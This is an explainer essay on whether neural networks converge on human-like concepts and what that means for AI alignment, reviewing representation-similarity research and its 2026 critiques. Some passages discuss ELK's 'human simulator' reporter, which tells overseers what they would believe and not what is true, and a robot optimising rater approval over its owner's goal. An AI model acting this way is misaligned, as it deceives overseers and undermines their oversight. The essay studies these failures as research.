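# Do shared concepts between neural networks and people make AI alignment easier?

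## What is the argument from shared concepts to safer AI?

The argument from shared concepts starts from the observation that neural networks trained by different teams in different ways often learn to categorise things in similar ways, and often in ways that people recognise. Some AI safety researchers infer that advanced AI systems will think in roughly human concepts, and that people will therefore find it easier to give them goals that fit human values. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument, and some accept the observation but reject the inference.

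A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Suppose a neural network runs a household robot that cooks and serves at dinner parties, and the robot's owner has given it a standing order not to harm the guests. When the robot's camera shows a guest reaching for a hot pan, the network turns the image into a pattern of internal activity, which researchers write down as a long list of numbers. That list is the network's *representation* of the scene. The network treats scenes as similar when their lists are similar.

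A *concept*, such as "guest" or "harm", is a distinction that a mind or a network draws and uses. In a network, it is often a direction or region in the space of its representations. If the representations of scenes where someone is about to get hurt all lie in one direction, and the network uses this to predict what happens next, it has something like a concept of danger, whether or not it has a word for it.

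Developers usually train such a network in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a huge body of data, much of it text and pictures made by people. Nobody explains harm to it at this stage, but a network that can distinguish a scald from a splash will be better at predicting how a story continues. *Fine-tuning* is further training that shapes behaviour. Raters might watch the robot serve a hundred dinners and score its conduct, while the training procedure adjusts the network towards higher scores. The raters' approval is a *proxy* for what the owner wants. It matches the owner's goal over those hundred dinners but may fail to match it at the next one, say if a guest gets hurt where no rater can see. *Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value, so an aligned robot also keeps guests safe when no rater is watching.

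Many papers use "alignment" in a sense that has nothing to do with an AI's goals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls two representations "aligned" when they agree on which inputs are alike. For example, a language model and an image model are aligned in this respect if the first places the word "apple" about as near to "orange" as the second places a picture of an apple to a picture of an orange. "Similarity" is a safer word for this, because a robot could group guests, knives and burns exactly as its owner does and still be dangerous to the guests. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) treats similarity as a clue, but not a guarantee, that a network uses concepts the way people do.

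### The worry about alien concepts

Someone who orders a robot, "Do not harm the guests," assumes that it has some counterpart to our concepts of "guest" and "harm". Many earlier writers on AI safety doubted that a robot would have such concepts.

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. They describe a mild form of the problem between adults and young children, who lack the adult concept of volume. Young children will insist that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so an adult and a child may fail to agree on a fair division of juice. Their machine example is a classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. The argument makes shared concepts a requirement for alignment, but it doesn't show that they are enough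 to produce it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the most careful statement of the worry. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for a plan whose predicted footage people would rate highly, but a plan can also earn a high rating by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must have information somewhere inside it that the camera no longer shows the room. The problem is how to extract that information.

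The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers could train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the right answer, but two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people can't tell what is happening, which is when the owner needs the truth. If someone asked the household robot "Has anybody been hurt?", a human simulator would reply with whatever the host would conclude from the video.

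Whether training produces the translator or the simulator depends a lot on how far the machine's concepts are from ours. Christiano and colleagues model both the person and the predictor as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. In an easy case, the person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Translation then takes only a short routine that goes through the points, finds the diamond and names the region. A training procedure that favours simple solutions should produce the translator, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

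If more layers separate the two webs, so that the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms or fields, the translation gets longer with every layer. Simulating a person gets no more complex, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the honest reporter. The report acknowledges that this example is not very realistic but suggests that other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect. If that is right, the closer the machine's concepts are to human ones, the shorter the translation, and the better the chance that a preference for simplicity selects the honest reporter.

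A system's *ontology* is its inventory of the kinds of things that exist, and researchers call matching a machine's ontology to a human one *ontology identification*. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues consider the most obvious mismatch unlikely, where a machine represents the world as atoms and people think in tables and chairs. They also describe a machine that forecasts human affairs from principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch that nobody could describe as a higher or lower level of abstraction, or perhaps as abstraction at all. They pointed to the large language models of the time, which contained some structures that researchers could recognise and a great many that they could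 not.

ARC did not claim to know that AI systems would have an alien ontology. It looks for worst cases, so an alien ontology only had to be possible to count against a proposal. Its report allows that language models may "mostly think in terms of the same concepts as humans". ARC was also unsure how much ontology identification matters, and wrote that it might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of getting honest answers out of a model, or 5%.

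### The argument in five premises

The argument from shared concepts is a bet that we are not in the worst case. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay that opposes the argument, fairly describes its appeal. If machines and people divide the world into similar concepts, then studying the inside of a network becomes a matter of "reading off a shared map". The argument needs five premises.

1. Capable networks converge: the more capable they become, the more alike they represent the world, even when developers train them separately.
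2. They converge on concepts close to human ones.
3. Human values, or at least the things those values are about, are among these concepts.
4. Training can attach a model's goals to a concept that the model already has.
5. The attachment holds as the model's ability grows.

Huh and colleagues defend a strong form of the first of these. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The alignment researcher John Wentworth holds a version of the first two. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he proposes that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same "natural abstractions", and that these are mostly the ones people use.

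All five premises are ultimately empirical, but the evidence for them varies widely in quality. Researchers can already measure whether networks resemble one another and whether they resemble people, though they argue about the measurements. The premise about values is partly conceptual, because finding human values inside a network requires knowing what sort of thing to look for. Wentworth admits in the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* that nobody knows this. Fine-tuning experiments on existing models can test whether training attaches goals to concepts. The last premise is about systems more capable than any now available for testing, so evidence from present models applies to it only by extrapolation.

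The premises can also fail in different ways. If networks do not converge, the household robot might still have a human concept of harm because its network learned from human text, but a researcher who found that concept in this year's model could not count on finding it in the next. If networks converge on something other than human concepts, every robot on the market would misread the dinner party in the same way. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that even a dataset that pooled everything would record the world through human instruments and human categories, so networks may agree because people made all their data. This seems tolerable for household robots, because a network that learns from human data would pick up human concepts either way. It is more serious for a system that learns mainly from some other source.

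If values are not among the shared concepts, the robot may have "guest", "knife" and "bruise" but no concept that matches what people mean by "harm", which includes a cruel remark but not a flu jab. The owner would have to build that concept from simpler ones, which might be feasible. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, an explainer for newcomers, notes that values could have natural abstractions as their inputs even if they are not natural abstractions themselves, which would narrow the search for them. This possibility is why the premise has its second clause.

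A failure of the fourth premise is more worrying because examining the robot's understanding would not reveal it. The robot would understand the order perfectly well but pursue something else, such as high marks from the raters. If only the fifth premise fails, the robot behaves well for years, until it can bring about situations in which its concept of harm and ours disagree. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay that accepts convergence but doubts how deep it goes, raises this possibility for the concept of goodness in current language models. That concept may agree with the human one in a very large number of cases, but a powerful search for the best-scoring outcome could still pick one on which the two disagree.

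### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite shared concepts as good news for safety do not all mean the same thing by it.

The weakest conclusion is that people can state their values in the model's terms. This requires the model to have human-like concepts, including concepts of values or of the things people value, but it requires no assumption about goals. Wentworth draws this conclusion in the AXRP interview, arguing that people care about trees, windows and trousers and hardly at all about quantum fields, so a sound theory of abstraction would enormously narrow the search for human values. That would answer a large part of ARC's worry, but it would not make the robot obey.

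A stronger conclusion is that shared concepts make values easier to target, so training needs less data or less luck to instil them. Carlsmith draws this conclusion in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He argues that pretraining gives a model concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, which makes them more likely to end up structuring its motivations. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have pointed human desires directly at reproductive fitness because until recently no human had the concept. His argument is about likelihoods, and it assumes only that training *can* attach goals to an existing concept.

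The strongest conclusion is that alignment comes by default. For that to happen, ordinary training must attach the goals to the right concept without anyone taking special care, and the attachment must last. This requires all five premises to hold, the fourth in a stronger form than the one stated above. *Alignment By Default* defends this outcome as a real possibility but puts its chance at only about 10%. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* is much more confident and argues that AI systems are already coming to do what people intend. Its evidence is the good behaviour of current language models, not shared concepts, so a reader could accept its conclusion and reject every premise in the list, or the reverse.

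Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists about alignment, deny that an AI system that understands human values will therefore care about them. According to Carlsmith, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current methods will probably produce systems with a tangle of inhuman drives that happened to earn reward in training. Carlsmith accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee caring, a point known in the debate as "the genie knows but doesn't care", but he disputes how much follows from it. He thinks that learning human concepts early makes an AI system more likely to care about human values, and that a system with somewhat alien motives could still follow instructions safely.

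## Do neural networks come to represent the world alike as they improve?

There is decent evidence for a weak version of the first premise. Networks from different developers often represent things in similar ways, and in the best-known tests the more capable networks resembled each other more closely. How similar they are in absolute terms depends heavily on the measure used.

### Comparing networks that share no units

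In two household robots from rival makers, unit 412 of one robot's network may respond to curved edges while unit 412 of the other's responds to red, or to nothing in particular. The two networks may not even have the same number of units. It would therefore be meaningless to compare, entry by entry, the lists of numbers the two networks produce for the same frying pan.

Researchers instead give two networks the same items, record which items each network represents as similar, and check how closely the two patterns match. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities".

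A small invented example shows how the scores work. Suppose a vision network and a language network each represent five kitchen items by a single number, which is the item's position on a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers per item.)

| Item | Position in vision network | Position in language network | Two nearest in vision | Two nearest in language | Neighbours in common |
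|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 0 | orange, pan | orange, knife | 1 |
| orange | 1 | 1 | apple, pan | apple, knife | 1 |
| pan | 2.5 | 6 | orange, apple | fork, knife | 0 |
| fork | 5.5 | 5 | knife, pan | knife, pan | 2 |
| knife | 6.5 | 4 | fork, pan | fork, pan | 2 |

The vision network puts the pan near the fruit, perhaps because all three are round, and the language network puts it with the cutlery.

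The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. If $S_f(i)$ and $S_g(i)$ are the sets of $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in networks $f$ and $g$, then for $n$ items

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 2$, the five items score 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 and 1, which average to 0.6. This is only slightly above chance, because each item has just four possible neighbours and picking two at random would score 0.5 on average.

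*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses every pair of items. The researcher lists the distances $d(i,j)$ between all pairs in each network, ten pairs in this case, and calculates the correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(d_f(i,j),\; d_g(i,j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

An ordinary correlation gives 0.34 for the kitchen items. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead.

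*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also uses all the items. The researcher subtracts the average representation from every item and then fills a table with the inner product of each pair, a number that is positive when two items lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for the two networks,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

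For the kitchen items this comes to 0.47. The same two networks therefore score 0.6, 0.34 or 0.47 depending on the measure, and a score on one measure is little guide to the score on another. RSA and CKA both depend on whether distances between items, such as the apple and the knife, are similar in the two networks, while the neighbour score depends only on which items are closest.

### Pictures against captions

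Researchers began comparing networks this way in the mid-2010s, mostly with vision models. A few studies found that stronger models were more alike. Huh and colleagues generalised from such findings to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They supported it with a survey of earlier work and two experiments of their own.

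One experiment compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using the neighbour score with $k = 10$. It grouped the networks by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could do nearly as well as the best network. The networks that did well on many tasks had similar representations, and the weak ones varied more. But 61 of the 78 were ResNets, an older design. Many of those were trained on synthetic images, and one wasn't trained at all. The other 17 were transformers, generally with richer training data. The strong networks may therefore have been similar partly because they shared a design or had similar training data.

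The other, more famous experiment compared vision models with language models. Networks that learn from the same pictures might agree only because they pick up the same quirks of those pictures. Agreement is harder to explain this way when one network has seen only pictures and the other has read only text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. They repeated this for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score.

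The better a language model predicted web text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Larger and better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with their captions, scored highest, as expected if the score is valid. Its score fell after further training on plain image classification.

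However, the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, fewer than two of the ten captions nearest to a given caption belonged to the ten pictures nearest to its picture. This is still far above chance, which would give about 0.01 according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues reran the test with one vision model and one language model, they got 0.135.

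Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong similarity plus noise or poor similarity with major differences left to explain. Some of the gap between 0.16 and 1 must come from the captions. A caption like "a dinner party" doesn't include enough detail to determine which other dinner parties *look* most like this one, so even two perfect networks would score below 1. In a follow-up test, they gave the language models longer and shorter descriptions of the same pictures, and the longer descriptions produced higher scores. This suggests that missing information explains part of the gap, but real differences in how the networks organise things could still explain much of it.

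The rise in similarity also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it hardly matters whether two networks agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related score, the trend grew clearer as the number fell. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that performance and similarity are linked only under the neighbour score, and counts this against the hypothesis. For the argument from shared concepts, agreement about close neighbours may matter most, since a concept groups things that are alike. But such agreement is much weaker than sharing a single representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and Koepke and colleagues run harder tests than the original, the first by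 correcting the scores for chance and the second by using millions of pictures.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models that represented data more like a leading vision model did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This fits the hypothesis but gives it little extra support. Larger language models do better on most tests, so almost any quantity that grows with model size would show the same correlation.

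### Why better networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect the trend to continue.

One reason networks might converge is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A robot that only has to tell pans from plates could use shape, shininess or the presence of a handle. If it also has to predict which objects will burn a guest, which will break when dropped and what the guests will say about the food, most of those shortcuts stop working. Cao and Yamins call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the *contravariance principle*. Predicting text from the whole internet amounts to an enormous number of tasks, so on this view very few representations should work for it.

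Size is another reason networks might come to represent the world alike. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks will then settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so they are more likely to converge on it, even if their designs differ.

But larger networks can also express more needlessly complicated representations that fit the data equally well, so size alone could just as easily drive networks apart. This is where simplicity comes in. Training tends to favour simple solutions even when nobody adds an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference gets stronger as networks grow. (ARC's hope for an honest reporter rested on the same preference.)

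These arguments are about tendencies, and they have a gap. Having to do many tasks restricts what information a representation must contain, but it doesn't obviously restrict how the network arranges that information. A network could hold the same information as another network in a stretched or twisted form, with different items close together, and undo the distortion in a later layer. Only the preference for simplicity makes this less likely, and what counts as simple may depend on the network's design. If so, similar designs could account for some of the convergence.

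### What colours show about the endpoint

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the networks would be converging to. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so no representation could converge to them. Huh and colleagues do give an exact answer for an idealised world, though, and it is simpler than the name "Platonic" might suggest.

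The answer uses *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose red makes up 10% of observations and orange 5%. If they were unrelated, 0.5% of pairs of nearby observations would consist of red followed by orange. If the true figure is 2%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. Colours that occur near each other less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

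Now take a *contrastive learner*, a network that receives pairs of observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. It makes the judgement from the inner product of its two representations, which serves as its measure of similarity. The ideal judge would set this number to the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. Let $p$ be the share of genuine pairs in training. Genuine pairs of red and orange turn up in proportion to $p\,P(\text{red},\text{orange})$ and unrelated ones in proportion to $(1-p)\,P(\text{red})\,P(\text{orange})$. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

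$$\langle f(\text{red}), f(\text{orange})\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{red},\text{orange}) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last term is the same for every pair of colours. So the similarity that the network learns is the PMI plus a constant.

Suppose every event in this world produces exactly one patch of colour and exactly one word. Then red and orange patches occur together exactly as often as the events that produce them, and so do the words "red" and "orange". The PMI is therefore the same for patches and for words, so a network trained only on patches and one trained only on words will learn the same similarities.

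This is a real derivation, but it takes a lot for granted:

- The world consists of separate events, with no continuous quantities.
- Each way of observing the world is free of noise and loses nothing, so that one could recover the event from the patch or from the word.
- The networks are contrastive learners, and "close together" means the same for both of them.
- They have enough data and good enough training to reach the best possible solution.
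- The pattern of co-occurrence is smooth enough for inner products to reproduce it, which they can't do for every table of numbers.

Real data routinely violates the second assumption. Huh and colleagues themselves note that the word "apple" does not specify whether the fruit is red or green. Most large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text rather than by judging pairs, so the proof applies to them only by analogy.

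Huh and colleagues checked the idea on real colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, calculated each pair's PMI, and arranged the colours so that those with high PMI lay close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models trained only on text, one contrastive and one predictive. After they rotated and scaled the arrangements to fit, the pictures and the words gave roughly the same layout, which resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

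The result is appealing, but colour is about the easiest case one could choose. There are few colours, people have a word for each of the main ones, and they lie in a space of only three dimensions. It is much harder to tell whether anything similar holds for "guest" or "harm". The derivation also shows that even the ideal endpoint is a record of which things occur together in the data, so two networks whose data show different things occurring together would have different endpoints.

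### Swapping parts and matching units

*Model stitching* provides evidence beyond similarity scores. A researcher uses a single simple layer to join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, and trains only the joining layer. If the hybrid works well, the late layers can evidently use the output of the other network's early layers. The *stitching penalty* is the hybrid's error minus the error of the network that contributed the late layers.

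Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, asked whether every good network is good in its own way (the "snowflakes" scenario) or all good networks are alike (the "Anna Karenina" scenario). When they joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another that differed only in its random starting values, accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. It fell by at most about 5 points when they joined a network trained on labelled pictures to one trained without labels. To check that the joining layer alone couldn't explain these results, they also tried the early layers of an untrained network, and accuracy fell sharply.

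CKA gave erratic results for the same networks, with scores sometimes close to 0 for two that differed only in their starting values. Bansal and colleagues think the problem is with CKA, because it counts every feature, useful or not. Adding a thousand random numbers to a representation would lower its CKA score with the original, but a stitching layer could give them zero weight.

They also found that replacing a network's early layers with those of a network trained on more data made it perform better. The stronger network seems to have learned a better version of something the weaker one could already use. If each network encoded information in its own unrelated way, better early layers from one would not help another.

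Stitching can work even between layers that should not contain the same thing. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes. In small image networks, they could join a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer finds a different representation that happens to produce the right answers. A low stitching penalty is therefore good evidence that two networks are compatible, but weaker evidence that they represent the world alike.

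Dravid and colleagues, in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), compared single units across eight vision models, some of which classify pictures while others generate them. For each comparison they had a generator produce 1,600 pictures, passed these to the other models, and recorded where in each picture every unit was active. They then looked for units in different models that were active in the same places, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. This typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, including parts of things, such as a nose or a hand, and visual features, such as an outline or the colour red. Nobody had labelled these concepts for the search.

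Fifty is a small number for models with many thousands of units. The method looks for matches, so it shows that some exist but reveals little about how much of each network has no counterpart. More recently, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes matching neurons in families of language models at five sizes, from about 400 million to about 13 billion parameters.

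Some support comes from models that don't work with pictures or text. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven models that predict how atoms interact. Different groups had built them with different designs and data, but the models represented an atom's surroundings in much the same way, and the researchers could join parts of different models together.

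### Translating without a dictionary

The most striking evidence comes from text embeddings. An *embedding model* is a network that turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Two models will generally give the same passage completely different embeddings. Researchers can train a translator between the two models' embeddings if they have enough passages embedded by both. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one without any passages in common.

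Jha and colleagues gave their method, vec2vec, a million embeddings from one model and a million embeddings of *different* passages from another. It trains a translator to meet several requirements at once. First, translated embeddings must be hard to distinguish from genuine ones, as judged by a separate network trained to tell them apart. Second, an embedding translated into the other model's space and back must return to where it started. Third, passages that were similar before translation must still be similar afterwards. When they dropped the second or third requirement, the translations became useless.

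Matching the two models' arrangements of passages is a bit like matching two unlabelled star charts by the shapes of their constellations. If the models arranged passages in unrelated ways, they would have no shapes in common.

Jha and colleagues tested their translator, vec2vec, by translating a passage's embedding from one model to another and ranking 8,192 genuine embeddings by how close they were to the result. By chance, the right one would rank about 4,096th on average. They tried 20 pairings among five models. Six were between models built on the same underlying network, whose embeddings were already so alike that the right one ranked first at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, the right one almost never ranked first without translation, but did so between 82% and 100% of the time with vec2vec.

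The translators were trained on people's questions and answers from Wikipedia. They still did well on tweets for most pairs of models, but medical records were much harder. Scores stayed perfect for some pairs, but for one pair the translator ranked the right record first only 1% of the time and about 1,400th on average. Translating to and from CLIP, which handles both text and images, worked for some models and failed for others. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best translator.

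Jha and colleagues describe their results as support for a "strong" Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that it is possible to translate between networks without any matching examples. That seems fair for text, but the hypothesis covers only networks with the same kind of data and the same training goal, and all five of the main models learned from text that people had written. They also did not test whether better models are easier to translate between. Like the Rosetta neurons, their result shows that networks are similar, but not that they become more similar as they improve, which convergence requires. The evidence for convergence still comes mainly from the comparisons by Huh and colleagues, with some support from stitching.

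### Where Huh and colleagues expect exceptions

The most basic reason Huh and colleagues give for why their hypothesis might fail is that pictures and text don't contain the same information. No description fully conveys what it is like to see a total solar eclipse, and no photograph shows that someone believes in freedom of speech. They suggest a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which two networks can agree only up to the information their data share. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers and thinks they are wrong, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia pictures and captions share an unusual amount of information by design. This matters for the household robot because many of the things people value are abstract, like freedom of speech, and harder to show in a picture than an apple is.

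They also say that convergence has not yet appeared everywhere, for example in robotics, where data are scarce and researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has since tested networks that predict what will happen next in five simulated control tasks. Those that used transformers to process images moved towards a shared representation during training, but the one that used a ResNet did not. This result gives some support for convergence in a new area, but suggests that it may depend on similar designs.

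Narrow systems may never converge on similar representations. There is little reason to expect a program that predicts protein structures to share any with one that keeps a car in its lane, and for a single task, a shortcut may work better than an accurate model of the world.

Finally, Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Network designs also succeed partly because they suit the available chips, which leaves fewer kinds of network to compare.

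## How much of the convergence survives stricter measurement?

In 2026, several research groups repeated the comparison between vision and language models with stricter controls. The models still agreed on broad categories, with both kinds tending to group dinner parties with dinner parties and cars with cars. Agreement on exact distances mostly disappeared, and the researchers dispute how much agreement remains at intermediate levels of detail.

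Networks can agree more or less strictly: on the distance between every pair of items, on which distances are longer than others, or only on which items are closest to each other. Networks that agree on all distances must also share neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it shows only one of the loosest. The colour derivation predicts that ideal networks will agree on every similarity, but the best-known experiment only counted shared neighbours.

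### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Two networks can get a high similarity score even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, identifies two causes, both of which get worse as networks grow.

One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. CKA in effect adds up the squared overlaps between every value in one representation and every value in the other. Even between unrelated networks, these overlaps are almost never zero, and because they are squared, they can't cancel out. Wider networks have more of them. For pure random noise with $n$ items and $d$ values per item, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, two noise representations would score about 0.2 if they had 256 values per item and about 0.8 if they had 4,096. In real representations, many of the values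 rise and fall together, so the inflation is smaller, but greater width still raises the score.

The neighbour score hardly suffers from this. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, however wide the networks are.

The other cause is depth, because Huh and colleagues kept only the best score from all the pairs of layers. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 such pairs, and the best of 768 scores will look good even if every score is due to chance. When Gröger and colleagues built fake networks out of random numbers, the best CKA score was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2.

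Their remedy, *null calibration*, measures the luck and subtracts it. They leave the pictures in order, shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random partner, and calculate the score again. After many shuffles they set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the score with the true pairing. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. To correct for depth, they repeat the entire search for the best layers on each shuffled set, so that the threshold includes the luck of picking.

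Suppose a small language model has a similarity score of 0.50 with a vision model, with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one has a score of 0.60, with a threshold of 0.52. The large model looks more similar to the vision model, but both language models have a calibrated score of 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the results for 204 pairings of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They found that the networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore proposed a more modest *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, named after Plato's student, which holds that networks converge on local relationships, or "who is near whom".

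This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, as Gröger and colleagues acknowledge, because networks that converged completely would also come to share neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero. The correction may go too far. Its threshold comes from the pair of layers that matches best by chance, which may not be the pair with the real similarity, so one very wide-ranging layer can raise the threshold for the whole network. In the first LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a steeply falling one (−0.85). They could predict the drop from features of single models, without comparing any two. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend with model size kept its direction. They conclude that convergence on overall structure is still an open question.

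### Fifteen million pictures

The original test used 1,024 pictures, so few that an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match to a photograph of a dinner party might be a wedding or a crowded café, and two networks could agree on it simply because the collection contained nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger galleries.

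With ten neighbours, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both models found better matches in the larger galleries, but they didn't find the same ones. For a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Most of the matches the two models still shared were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

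A stricter test lowers any score, so pairs of models of the same kind are a useful baseline. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so networks of the same kind have a good deal of fine-grained agreement.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the link between ability and similarity extends to newer models. They ran the original test on 55 language models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the original study, on at least one benchmark. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average for each one. The trend partly continued on predicting Wikipedia text and completing everyday scenarios, two tests closer to what language models learn in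 pretraining.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, general knowledge correlated at 0.46 with similarity to a vision model when the captions came from Wikipedia. The correlation rose to 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written to describe the pictures, and was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. It apparently depended on how well the captions described the pictures rather than on their length. Similarity to the vision model correlated even more strongly with performance on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with performance on school mathematics, which has less to do with how things look.

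This is decent evidence that the trend has not stopped. But the correlation covers old and new models together, so it could stay high even if the newest ones had levelled off. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they did not test the finer agreement that vanished in the larger galleries.

### Whether the nearest 1% counts as local

Koepke and colleagues think Gröger and colleagues misread their own result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%. In a gallery of 15 million, the nearest 1% is 150,000 pictures, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the gallery size ($k = n/100$), the score stayed stable, and at a million pictures the link with language ability reappeared. They interpret the "local" agreement that survives calibration as agreement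 about coarse categories.

Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging the gallery while keeping ten neighbours shortens the distances over which the test compares the networks. At least part of the fall in the score therefore comes from a change in what the test measures, and doesn't mean that the agreement in the small gallery was an illusion.

These positions are closer than they sound, since everyone accepts that the score is stable when the number of neighbours grows with the gallery. "Local" is a poor word for the nearest 1% of a whole gallery. But Koepke and colleagues have the stronger argument about fine detail, because pairs of models of the same kind scored far higher than mixed pairs on the same harder test.

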